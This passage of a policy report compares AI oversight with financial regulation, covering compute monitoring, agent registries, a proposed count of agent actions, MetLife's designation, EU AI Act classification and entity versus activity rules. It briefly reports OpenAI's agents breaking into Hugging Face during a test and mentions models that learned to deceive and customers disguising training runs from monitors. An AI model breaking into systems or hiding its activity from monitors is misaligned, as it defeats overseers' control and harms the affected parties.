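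Software can also infer what a customer is doing from patterns in power and network use. In one set of tests, classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Even that accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 200 are AI training, and the software classifies 95% of training jobs and 95% of other jobs correctly. It would correctly flag 190 training jobs and wrongly flag 490 others, so only 28% of its alarms would be right. Nobody has systematically tested how well these classifiers work when a customer disguises its training run.

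All these checks suit training runs better than agents. The thousand busy copies of a 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example use 6 × 10^20 FLOP a day, which about 17 chips could supply if each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, the chips would take about 46 years to reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A thousand agents could therefore do a great deal of work or harm in a day without triggering a warning designed to catch large training runs.

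Meters on chips could in principle count all computation, including in private data centres. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for this, but they were designed for finding faults and would do little to stop an owner from falsifying the count. Chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and the new chips would take about four more years to come into wide enough use. Even a perfect meter would show only how much an agent computed, not what it did with its tools.

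### Registration and identifiers

Governments usually learn who is in a market by making participants register. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the United States registers cars, pesticides and medical devices but has no registry specifically for AI. China registers algorithms and chatbots. In 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues proposed that developers register their most advanced models and tell the government, in confidence, about each model's size, training data, tests and known risks. Developers would not have to meet any safety standard to register.

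Hadfield proposes a separate registry for agents, mainly so that people can find out whom to sue. A company that does business in an American state must name someone there to receive legal papers. An agent that signs a contract with a supplier would similarly need to be publicly linked to a person or company responsible for it. Commercial customers and trading partners would have to check the registration, much as employers must check that a new worker may legally work. The government could stop a dangerous agent from doing business by cancelling its registration, because nobody could then lawfully deal with it.

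The registry would depend on agents identifying themselves reliably, and most do not. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifying details that a website can check. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or office connection. Only ChatGPT Agent attaches a digital signature to each request, which a website can verify against a published key. The signature proves which product sent the request but not which user instructed it, so a registry would have to link the request to the user.

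Some companies dispute that their agents should have to identify themselves. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant, and Amazon has threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser, Comet, does not announce itself as an agent. Registration would work best for agents that trade with established businesses. It would miss agents that pass as people or whose trading partners do not check. Hadfield leaves open whether a company should have to check the registration of a model it downloads and uses only for its own work.

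### Tests by government institutes

Unlike an incident report, testing can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has used it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. No law compels developers to take part, so one could refuse when the results were most likely to be embarrassing.

The value of a test also depends on the tester's access. According to Hadfield, someone who can only send questions to a finished model cannot tell how much filters affect its answers, or whether the developer later changed the model. Even full access to the model would not show how customers use it. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents that cover only the model can give regulators false assurance, because an agent's risk also depends on its tools and its freedom to act. An institute can examine the three main model families thoroughly without seeing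 the background-check service that a customer connects to a hiring agent.

### An original sketch of a yearly count for agents

A regulator could combine these sources in a count modelled on the FSB's. The design below is original to this report, and nobody has tried it.

A regulator needs a unit for counting what AI agents do, just as the FSB measures shadow banking in dollars. One candidate is the external action, meaning a single use of a tool that changes something outside the agent's workspace, such as sending a message, paying a bill or deleting a customer's record. Reading a web page would not count. The regulator would first estimate how many external actions agents take in its country, broken down by the company running the agent, the model and the rules that apply.

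It would then narrow the total to agents able to do at least one of the following:

- move money or make contracts;
- run code on, or change, other people's computer systems;
- influence decisions about someone's job, credit or medical care;
- operate physical equipment, including laboratories;
- build or train AI models;
- do something else that officials consider dangerous but cannot yet classify.

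The last entry is included because private credit grew in a form that did not fit the FSB's categories. Officials would classify an agent by its tools and permissions, ignoring its safeguards and its maker's sales material. A general office agent would enter the narrow count when a customer connected it to a recruitment inbox, even if its maker had excluded hiring as a use. The classification would determine only whether officials monitored the agent, not whether any legal duty applied.

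The regulator would score the agents that remain.

| Indicator | Calculation | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved actions | External actions that no person approved ÷ all external actions | Company running the agent |
| Irreversible actions | External actions that nobody can undo within a day ÷ all external actions | Company running the agent |
| Stopping time | Minutes from an order to stop until the last copy stops | Practice drills |
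| Shared dependence | External actions by agents on the most-used model family ÷ all external actions | Model developers |
| Untested combinations | External actions by agents that nobody has tested with their current tools ÷ all external actions | Builders and customers |
| Untraceable actions | External actions that the recipient cannot link to a responsible company ÷ all external actions | Websites and trading partners |
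| Incident rate | Reported incidents per million external actions | Incident reports and usage records |

Two hypothetical agents show why one indicator would not be enough. Each takes 2 million external actions a month and causes 12 reported incidents, or 6 per million actions. The first handles office email. It takes 75% of its actions without approval, but only 5% of all its actions are irreversible. The second pays suppliers. It takes only 10% of its actions without approval, but 60% of all its actions are irreversible. Judged by incident rate alone, the two look equally risky. To compare them, the regulator would need to know how many actions were both unapproved and irreversible. The percentages above don't settle this, since the payment agent's total could be anywhere between zero and 200,000 a month.

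The regulator could check the count against developers' sales, much as commercial data exposed the gap in private credit. If developers reported selling 100 trillion tokens for use in agents and the surveyed companies accounted for only 70 trillion, the difference would give a rough idea of how much the survey had missed. Neither figure would include agents running on downloaded models. Cloud providers' records could help estimate some of that activity, but not what runs on private machines.

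Developers could supply part of the data quickly. They can count a model's tool calls, though they may not know whether the tool worked or whether a person approved the action. The companies running agents know more, but most have no duty under the EU's AI Act to keep such records, and the logging duty for high-risk systems does not yet apply. The regulator could start with a sample of companies, which would spare small firms from filing monthly reports. It would need to publish faster than the FSB, whose figures are almost a year old when they appear.

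## Who decides whether a new product belongs to a regulated category?

There are three ways to regulate a risky product that falls outside existing rules. A regulator can interpret an existing definition by function, treating the product like regulated products that have the same economic effect. It can designate a product or company by name, if the law gives it that power. Or a legislature can amend the definition, or let an agency do so. Interpreting by function is quickest and gives firms the least warning, while amendment can take years.

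| Method | Who decides | Time taken | How a firm can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional reading | A supervisor, then a court if the firm sues | Immediate for one product, but possibly years before a court settles the meaning | Argue that the wording does not stretch so far |
| Designation | An authority named in the law | 17 months for the insurer MetLife, from notice to decision | Hearing, lawsuit, later review |
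| Amendment | A legislature, or an agency with delegated power | More than six years for UK cryptoassets, from first warning to new law | Comment or lobby beforehand; sue if an agency made the change |

### Reading banking rules by function

Before the financial crisis, EU rules required a bank that guaranteed someone's debt to hold as much capital as if it had made the loan itself. But a bank that offered a credit line of less than a year needed no capital for it, because the rules treated such credit lines as low-risk. Banks therefore gave their conduits credit lines of just under a year and routinely renewed them. A bank that backed €1 billion of ordinary company loans this way needed no capital, whereas a guarantee would have required €80 million.

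Tröger (2014), in *How Special Are They?*, argued that supervisors should have treated these credit lines as guarantees. The conduits depended on the bank to keep renewing its support, so the bank bore the full credit risk, regardless of how that support was labelled in the contract.

His case starts from the purpose of bank regulation. Insured depositors, and investors who expect a rescue, lend to banks without charging enough for the risk, so banks borrow too much and take too many chances. Capital rules counteract this. Shadow banks can also raise money too cheaply, because investors misjudge the risk or count on support, so the same reason for regulation applies to them. On this view, supervisors could close many loopholes without new laws by interpreting rules according to their purpose.

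According to Tröger, closing loopholes one at a time has worked poorly. After the crisis, accounting bodies made it harder for banks to keep conduits off their balance sheets. Some banks then sold the riskiest slice of a conduit to an outsider, which again let them keep its assets off their balance sheets.

Functional reading reduces legal certainty. Suppose a bank followed the words of the directive when it signed a 364-day credit line in 2005, and its supervisor demanded €80 million of capital for it in 2006. The bank would also have to wonder whether its loans to other customers needed more capital, since a manufacturer's overdraft may also run for less than a year and be renewed every time. The supervisor could distinguish the two by asking whether the bank could realistically refuse to renew, but a bank cannot be sure of the answer in advance. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, whom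 Tröger cites, has argued that cautious firms facing real penalties treat broad principles as strict rules. They may then avoid useful products that a supervisor would have allowed.

Tröger expects his approach to remove only products designed to get round the rules and to leave efficient innovation alone. But many products both get round the rules and innovate efficiently. Money market funds, for example, escaped the cap on deposit interest and also gave small savers access to Treasury bills they could not afford to buy directly.

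Functional reading also works only where a rule's wording allows it. In 2004 US regulators deliberately set the capital charge for conduit credit lines at a tenth of the normal amount, and a supervisor could hardly have read that as the full amount. Where the wording is open, supervisors could reduce the uncertainty by announcing a new reading in advance and applying it only to new contracts. That would be fairer but slower, and it would give firms time to design products that avoid the new reading.

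### How MetLife entered and left a category

In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council can put a nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's financial distress, or the nature of its business, could threaten US financial stability. At least two-thirds of the voting members, including the Secretary, must agree, which means seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled.

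The council told MetLife in July 2013 that it was under consideration. Its staff met the company's representatives 12 times over the next year, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. After a hearing, the council voted 9–1 on 18 December 2014 to designate the company, and MetLife sued.

In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), federal judge Rosemary Collyer first considered whether MetLife was a nonbank financial company, which Congress had defined as one with at least 85% of its revenue or assets in financial activities. MetLife argued that its foreign business did not count, because the statute describes insurance "in any State". More than 25% of its revenue and more than 30% of its assets were abroad, so on its reading neither share could reach 85%. The council replied that in 2000, when MetLife wanted to become a financial holding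 company, it had certified that the vast majority of its subsidiaries did financial work. Collyer held that MetLife met the definition.

She struck down the designation anyway, because of how the council had reached it. The council had said in its 2012 guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it considered the damage that MetLife's distress could do without assessing that vulnerability. Collyer found that it had also abandoned its definition of a threat as an impairment of the financial system severe enough to do significant damage to the wider economy. An agency may change its policy if it explains why, but the council insisted that it had not changed its policy.

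The council had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer held that this was unreasonable under a 2015 Supreme Court decision about an environmental rule. The cost would have been hard to estimate because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards MetLife would have to meet.

The ruling left the council's power intact and did not find that MetLife was safe. In principle, the council could have tried again with better reasons. The government instead appealed and then dropped the case in 2018, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

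The council designated only three other nonbank companies in this way, and had released all of them by 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) gives their histories. The lender GE Capital sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86% before its release, so designation may have made it safer. The insurer Prudential had more assets when it left than when it entered, and the council blacked out much of the explanation it published. The Federal Reserve never finished the special standards for designated nonbanks, so none of the four companies had to meet them.

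Payment and clearing systems have stayed designated much longer than companies have. The council designated eight of these systems in 2012, and all eight are still designated. The Congressional Research Service thinks these designations caused little controversy because the new duties resembled existing ones and each system kept its regulator. Designated systems also gained access to Federal Reserve accounts and emergency loans, so they had something to lose by leaving. The designated companies were offered little in return for extra supervision.

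### The council's changing guidance

The law on designating companies has stayed much the same since 2010, but the council has changed its guidance on using that power with each recent administration. In 2019, under President Trump, it made designation a last resort and said it would first ask existing regulators to deal with a risky activity wherever it occurred. In 2023, under President Biden, it removed that condition and two others. U.S. Treasury (2026) reported that the council voted unanimously in March 2026 to publish a proposal that would restore all three.

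| Question | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the council try an activity-based approach first? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must benefits justify costs? | Yes | No such commitment | Yes |
| Does it assess how likely distress is? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What is a "threat"? | Severe damage to the wider economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support economic activity | Severe damage to the wider economy |

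The proposal, in the Federal Register (2026), would also add new steps. The council could write to a regulator about a risk and ask what it planned to do by a set date. According to *FSOC Proposes Revised Framework for Nonbank Financial Company Designations*, a company under review would learn what it could change to avoid designation and would generally have 180 days to do it.

The cost-benefit test depends heavily on how much supervision would reduce a company's chance of failure, which nobody can estimate well. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $200 billion and supervising it would cost $300 million a year. If supervision would cut the yearly chance of failure from 0.5% to 0.3%, the expected benefit is 0.2% of $200 billion, or $400 million, and the council should designate the company. If supervision would cut the chance only from 0.1% to 0.06%, the benefit is $80 million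 and the council should not. Both estimates could look reasonable in a calm year. The council partly allows for this uncertainty: it would assume a period of financial stress when assessing the company, use ranges where suitable, and count benefits that it cannot put in dollars. It would not require distress to be likely.

The 2023 guidance carries the opposite legal risk, because it has no cost-benefit test and a newly designated company could make the argument that succeeded for MetLife. But one trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and the government dropped its appeal, which left the point unsettled.

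The council took comments on the proposal until 14 May 2026. In July it discussed them and was still working on a final version (U.S. Treasury, *Readout*, 2026). The only votes reported from its 29 September meeting were on its budget and minutes (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026). The 2023 guidance, which the council had voted unanimously to replace, was therefore apparently still in force at that point.

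These changes have made little visible difference to who is covered. There is no public record of the council starting to designate any company since 2014, even under the easier terms of 2023. An authority can have broad power to respond to new risks but not use it for political reasons. The Congressional Research Service suggests that four companies were too few, since each could complain that its rivals had not been designated.

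### Who decides what an AI system is for?

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of an AI system makes the first decision about whether it is high-risk, based on the system's "intended purpose". The European Commission explains that this follows EU product safety law, and that the classification depends on both what the system does and what it is used for. A CV sorter's function usually matches its provider's description, but a general office agent can sort CVs even if its provider never mentions hiring.

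Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a disclaimer does not keep such an agent out of the high-risk class if its advertising suggests a high-risk use. This is close to Tröger's approach because officials would look beyond the disclaimer. But unlike Tröger, the guidelines would still have them judge the system mainly by what its provider says about it, in advertisements as well as the small print.

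A provider could object that the Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies, and that a provider that does not mention hiring has not specified it. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses that a provider did not intend but could expect. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks of such misuse. If an agent were high-risk just because a customer might use it for hiring, there would be little reason to have two terms.

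That objection is strong if an agent's provider has said little about its uses, but weaker if the provider advertises the agent for "any task in your office". Hiring is an office task, and the definition expressly includes sales material, so the Commission can rely on the advertising instead of on what the provider could foresee.

Another objection rests on Article 25, under which a customer becomes the provider if it turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The article names general-purpose systems, so lawmakers evidently expected some of them to start outside the high-risk class. The draft allows for this, since a system starts outside the class if its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. But fewer systems would start outside under the draft than under a reading that treated a provider's silence about high-risk uses as excluding them.

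An assistant advertised for everything is arguably intended for hiring, marking exams and judging credit applications. Its provider would then have to assess it for each of these uses, including some that no customer may ever try. Most providers would probably exclude those uses instead.

The guidelines could settle how officials apply the Act, but only courts can give a binding interpretation of it. The high-risk duties for sensitive areas do not begin until December 2027, so a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice is probably years away. Until then, a provider has to choose its wording without knowing whether a court will accept it.

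Amending the list of high-risk uses offers more certainty within narrow limits. The European Commission reviews the list every year and can update it, but Article 7 of the Act allows it to add uses only within the eight areas lawmakers chose. Employment is one of those areas, so the Commission could, for example, add agents that negotiate pay with job applicants if their risk was comparable to that of uses already on the list. Adding a new area, such as agents that trade goods for their owners, would require new legislation. The European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, can block an addition within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

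### Designating a model, and arguing against the presumption

The EU presumes that an AI model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the provider has to argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, but then it has to make the case itself. It can do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

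To designate a smaller model, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. They cover the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

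If a model falls just below the threshold but works unusually well on its own, the Commission could point to its autonomy, its test results and any large base of business customers. No single criterion is decisive. This flexibility lets officials respond to capabilities that nobody considered when choosing the threshold, but it makes the result hard for a developer to predict.

Starting six months after designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but it must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months. MetLife's case suggests that if the Commission departs from its published criteria without explanation, it gives the provider an easy argument.

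Quick designation matters more for models than it did for insurers, because a developer may replace its leading model in six months, while MetLife was still much the same company after 17. The Act sets no minimum period before designation, so the Commission could move much faster than the American council. Designation might also cover later versions that the developer makes by training the model further, but probably not a new model trained from scratch.

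When a provider notifies the European Commission that a model will cross the threshold for presumed systemic risk, it can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no such risk. The Commission says it may lift the presumption if the model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model remains in the category.

This test changes as the technology advances, even while the threshold stays fixed. A model trained inefficiently with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the most capable in 2023 but far behind the leaders in 2026. As more models pass the threshold, exemptions could keep the list short, but the Commission's small staff would have to judge each request individually. Officials would also need to run some capability tests themselves, because a developer seeking an exemption benefits if its model scores badly.

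The Commission can also change the compute threshold, and add benchmarks and other indicators, to keep up with better algorithms or hardware. It follows the same procedure as for the list of high-risk uses, and Parliament or the Council can object. Raising the threshold would spare many providers from arguing for an exemption, while lowering it would mean that developers of smaller models had to argue for one, instead of the Commission having to argue that their models should be covered.

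### Can American agencies update the definition of a frontier model?

An American agency can usually change a definition only if a statute or the president has given it that power. A definition in a statute is harder to challenge in court and to update. An agency can revise its own definition more quickly and with more technical knowledge, but it cannot override the words the legislature chose. Lawmakers can combine the two approaches by writing a broad definition and letting an agency fill in the details, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains.

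President Biden's 2023 order on AI did something similar without Congress. It described dangerous models in general terms and required the Department of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until Commerce did so, companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The arrangement was flexible, but it depended on the president and ended when President Trump revoked the order.

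California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how the details of such a power can limit its use. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26. The final version covered a newly trained model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Three hypothetical models show the difference.

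| Model | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 operations, $15 million, expected to match a 10^26 model from 2024 | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $60 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $150 million | Covered | Covered |

From 2027, a state agency could have changed the final version's compute threshold but not its cost threshold. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, the first model would still not have been covered, because it cost only $15 million. The agency could therefore have used this power as intended and still not covered the efficient models that the early version was meant to cover.

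SB 53, the law that California did pass, gives its agency less authority. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model" and "frontier developer". Only the legislature can change them, which gives developers more stable definitions but may slow the state's response when capable models fall below the threshold.

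Federal agencies have no comparable definition to update, since Congress has not passed a counterpart to SB 53. A functional reading of an older, more general law would be a weak basis for federal rules on frontier models. Since 2024, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They also expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. A law that expressly told an agency to revise a compute threshold would be a much safer basis, though a court could still review whether the agency had stayed within its instructions and explained its choice.

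Changing a technology's official name does not by itself change which systems are regulated. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order left the legal definition of AI as it was, so it did not add any systems to a regulated category or remove any. By contrast, if California's legislature lowered the threshold in SB 53 from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, the law would cover more developers even though the term "frontier model" stayed the same.

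## Which follows shifts in capability better, rules on activities or rules on entities?

Rules on entities follow shifts in capability better while the capability stays inside a few large developers, because those companies remain covered when they change how they build or use their models. Rules on activities work better once other companies turn the models into agents. Neither helps much when someone downloads a capable model and runs it privately. These judgements rest mainly on argument and the history of banking, since the AI laws that could test them are new or not yet in force.

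### What do the two terms mean?

*Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) classifies financial rules by what they constrain. The paper was written for the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. Under this classification, an activity-based rule limits one activity regardless of what else the firm does, while an entity-based rule limits a combination of activities inside one firm. A cap on a mortgage's size relative to the house's value is activity-based because it depends only on the loan. A capital requirement is entity-based because it links how a bank funds itself to what it lends.

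In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) classify AI rules mainly by what triggers them. They call a rule entity-based if it applies because of a fact about the company, such as its spending, even if the resulting duty concerns a single model.

The two definitions can classify the same rule differently. A mortgage cap that applies only to banks is activity-based by the first definition and entity-based by the second. Borio and colleagues note that limiting such caps to banks leaves room for avoidance. The American guidance on leveraged lending had this design. Its duty concerned one kind of loan, but only banks met its trigger, and nonbanks took up much of the business. The comparison below follows Ball and Ramakrishnan's usage because a rule's trigger determines who stays covered when capability moves.

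Rules on uses, which people who write about AI often contrast with rules on models, are only one kind of activity-based rule. Sorting job applicants with AI is an activity, but so are training a model, modifying one, and running a thousand agents. Lawmakers could rewrite the EU's compute threshold as a rule on "training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP" and it would cover the same companies. Even a trigger based on research spending measures an activity, added up across a company for a year. In practice, these rules differ in whether the regulator adds up compute for each model, actions for each agent, or spending for each company. Evidence that rules on uses work badly is therefore not evidence against every activity-based rule.

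### A grid of activities and entities

In 2014 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) set out the problem as a grid of four activities and three types of firm. A rule that covers only one type of firm stops applying to an activity that moves to another type (migration), while a rule on the activity itself would still apply. But the activity rule would not apply if firms switched to a different activity with a similar economic result (substitution). The IMF concluded that effective regulation of shadow banking had to cover both activities and entities.

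The same grid applies to AI. Suppose an entity rule covers frontier developers, whatever they do, and an activity rule covers anyone who runs agents at scale for customers.

| Activity | Frontier developer | Product company | Cloud host | Individual user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Entity rule | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Modifying a model | Entity rule | Neither | Neither | Neither |
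| Adding scaffolding | Entity rule | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Running agents at scale for customers | Both | Activity rule | Activity rule | Activity rule |
| Using agents for one's own work | Entity rule | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The two rules cover eight of the twenty combinations. If customers switch from a frontier developer's agents to a product company's, the activity rule still applies. If the developer stops selling agents and uses them for its own research, the entity rule still applies. But if the product company stops serving customers and uses its agents to trade on its own account, neither rule applies.

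Many of the empty cells should probably stay empty. A student who gives a small model a web-search tool, for example, is in one of them. Goemans and colleagues think that product companies should share responsibility for frontier risks when their systems are much more capable than the underlying model, but they admit that it would be hard to find those companies among so many product companies. The grid also simplifies the position of cloud hosts, which often rent out chips without running the agents themselves.

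A new activity would add a row to the grid. Nobody could have named it in an activity rule in advance, but the entity rule would cover it in the first column from the day it appeared. This is the best reason to use entity rules for a technology that changes quickly.

### The argument for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the premise that frontier rules exist to help governments and the public learn about risks before anyone agrees on which properties of a model are dangerous. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous properties would come too late, and it would reward developers for not looking for them.

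Lawmakers therefore need a proxy for danger, and training compute is a poor one. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was far smaller than the full o1 model but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Its training almost certainly used less compute than the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Automated research could make the proxy worse. Suppose a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the second model should be covered because a covered model helped design it, and whether the answer changes if people did half the work.

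Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on uses fail for a different reason. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have made developers, distributors and many business users write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other important services. It defined a decision so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Users also can't do much about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

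This objection is strong against broad definitions and compulsory paperwork but much weaker against a narrow rule on a specific result. The Illinois law on AI in recruitment, for instance, bans discriminatory effects and so leaves most harmless uses alone.

Some risks belong to the company as a whole. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own two models that are dangerous only together, such as a highly capable agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge. Testing each model separately could miss the danger.

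Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each product. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like the financial product, because its safety depends on continuous work by the company that runs it.

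They conclude that a characteristic of the company should determine whether the rules apply. In their illustrative wording, a law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Lawmakers could choose another figure or count only spending on compute. The duties could range from publishing information to supervision as close as that of nuclear power plants.

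With this trigger, the law would not need to define a "new model", because reporting would not depend on whether a company called a change a new model, an update or a different product. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found, and sooner if it was about to make a decision likely to increase either.

### Would a spending trigger miss capable companies?

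A $1 billion spending trigger would cover far fewer companies than the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues estimate that a training run of that size costs about $7 million, so a company could do 100 of them for $700 million and stay below the trigger if it spent less than $300 million on other AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the rule to cover few companies because they count only five to ten American firms at the frontier and expect regulators to have little time and expertise to spare.

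*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises against triggers based on general features of a company, such as its number of employees. It points out that small companies can build influential models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did. Such triggers could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only trying out AI.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger counts only spending on AI research, so it avoids the second problem but not the first. A company that reached the frontier for $300 million would fall outside a $1 billion threshold, just as an efficient model falls outside a compute threshold. A spending threshold should still become outdated more slowly than one based on compute, because leading companies tend to put what they save into more research, as Cursor's plans for a much larger model suggest.

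A regulator must also be able to check the trigger. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may conclude it does not, as happened with an earlier AI law in New York. Companies already calculate research spending for their accounts and taxes, so an auditor would have records to work from. Training compute is harder to verify because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, regulators rely on developers' own figures.

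### Could a developer split itself up?

A company could try to avoid a $1 billion spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. If three subsidiaries each spent $400 million, none would reach the trigger, although the group would have spent $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before. Banking law uses common-control tests, which treat companies under the same control as one, and labour and bankruptcy law have similar tools. A sudden division would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

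That works well for subsidiaries, but it does not cover independent companies that divide the work. Suppose one company spends $600 million pretraining a model and publishes it, and another spends $600 million training it further. Neither controls the other, and neither reaches the threshold, but together they have spent as much as the three subsidiaries. Cursor and Moonshot AI, which developed Cursor's base model, divided the work this way, though nothing suggests they did so to avoid a rule.

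A company can also gain capability through spending that does not count as research. If it pays $2 billion a year to run agents on rented models but spends $50 million on developing AI, the trigger does not cover it. Lawmakers could also count the cost of running models, but many large employers would then come under a rule meant for a handful of developers.

### What if dangerous capability spreads?

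The objection Ball and Ramakrishnan take most seriously is that models well behind the frontier could become dangerous. A rule on the largest developers would then miss many of the people able to help make a biological weapon. They still think an entity rule would be necessary, because the leading companies would have the most capable agents and the newest risks. They write that they have no "very good answer" for the systems behind the frontier.

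They consider a second entity rule for the companies just behind the leaders, but doubt that a dangerous ability would stay limited to a manageable number of firms for long. Strict rules on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

The best open models are only months behind, so this problem is no longer distant. An entity rule can still give governments some warning. If a covered developer reports in January that its new model can find serious security flaws unaided, software companies have a few months to fix their products before a downloadable model can do the same. The warning is useful only if the developer tests for the ability and reports it promptly.

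Governments may also restrict the wrong thing when capability spreads. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) criticises Washington for using trade and sanctions powers in a dispute over open models, when the misconduct the government itself described was chip smuggling and fraudulent access to American models. A law can forbid both activities without restricting everyone who publishes a model.

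### The case for rules on activities

Activity rules apply to whoever takes up the activity, including companies that did not exist when lawmakers wrote the rule. They also suit harms that many firms cause together. BIS's *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), the longer version of Borio and colleagues' paper, proposes that activity rules in finance are justified when an activity can fail even if the firms performing it do not.

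Agents could meet that test. Suppose 200 small companies use agents built on one model to pay suppliers, and an error in the model makes them all send payments twice on the same morning. Every company might survive, but the payment system could jam. Entity rules would not single out any of these companies because of their size. A rule on payment agents could limit how many payments they send in an hour, whoever runs them.

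*AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) argues that risk arises when someone gains access to a particular capability and misuses it. Stout suggests that providers watch for unusual use and perhaps check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive capabilities, while the law sets clear rules against specific misuse. He opposes a broader system of licensed auditors because the firms they assess would pay them, as rated firms pay credit-rating agencies. Auditors would also need legal categories precise enough to audit against, and he doubts that these exist.

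Stout's approach suits deliberate misuse better than accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, there was no malicious customer for an identity check to stop. His approach also depends on large companies to check identities, so it would need to place duties on some entities even though it targets an activity.

The activity is also hard to find. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider could combine several weak signals, inspecting a customer's records only if software detected possibly dangerous content, computation rose sharply at the same time, and the customer's verified business did not explain either. This would intrude less than reading everything, but nobody has shown that it would be lawful, affordable and accurate enough.

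In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers rules on domestic applications broadly feasible but sees structural limits on controlling development at the global frontier. A government can usually find the bank or hospital that uses an agent within its borders, but the developer may be abroad.

### Why banking scholars want both

*Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, 2019) explains why activity rules alone cannot keep a large financial firm safe. The insurer AIG nearly collapsed in 2008 because its derivatives business and its securities lending made each other's problems worse. Rules that test each business separately could miss this. A hypothetical firm with $12 billion in cash and two businesses, each of which might suddenly need $10 billion, would pass a separate test for each. If both needed the money on the same day, the firm would be $8 billion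 short.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's pair of models is a close AI counterpart, since each model could pass its own test. In finance, Kress and colleagues also think dangerous firms are easier to identify than dangerous activities, because firms keep inventing activities to avoid the rules.

Kress and colleagues do not want entity rules alone, however. Activity rules can deal with many firms making the same mistake, and with business that moves to firms outside the entity rule. But American regulators are badly placed to write them. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which designated MetLife, can only recommend that other agencies regulate an activity. By 2019 it had done so once, for money market funds, and the SEC adopted weaker reforms than the council had proposed. Kress and colleagues would create a single financial stability regulator with authority over activities in every part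 of finance. A rule on AI agents would face the same problem of divided authority, because agents already work in industries with different regulators.

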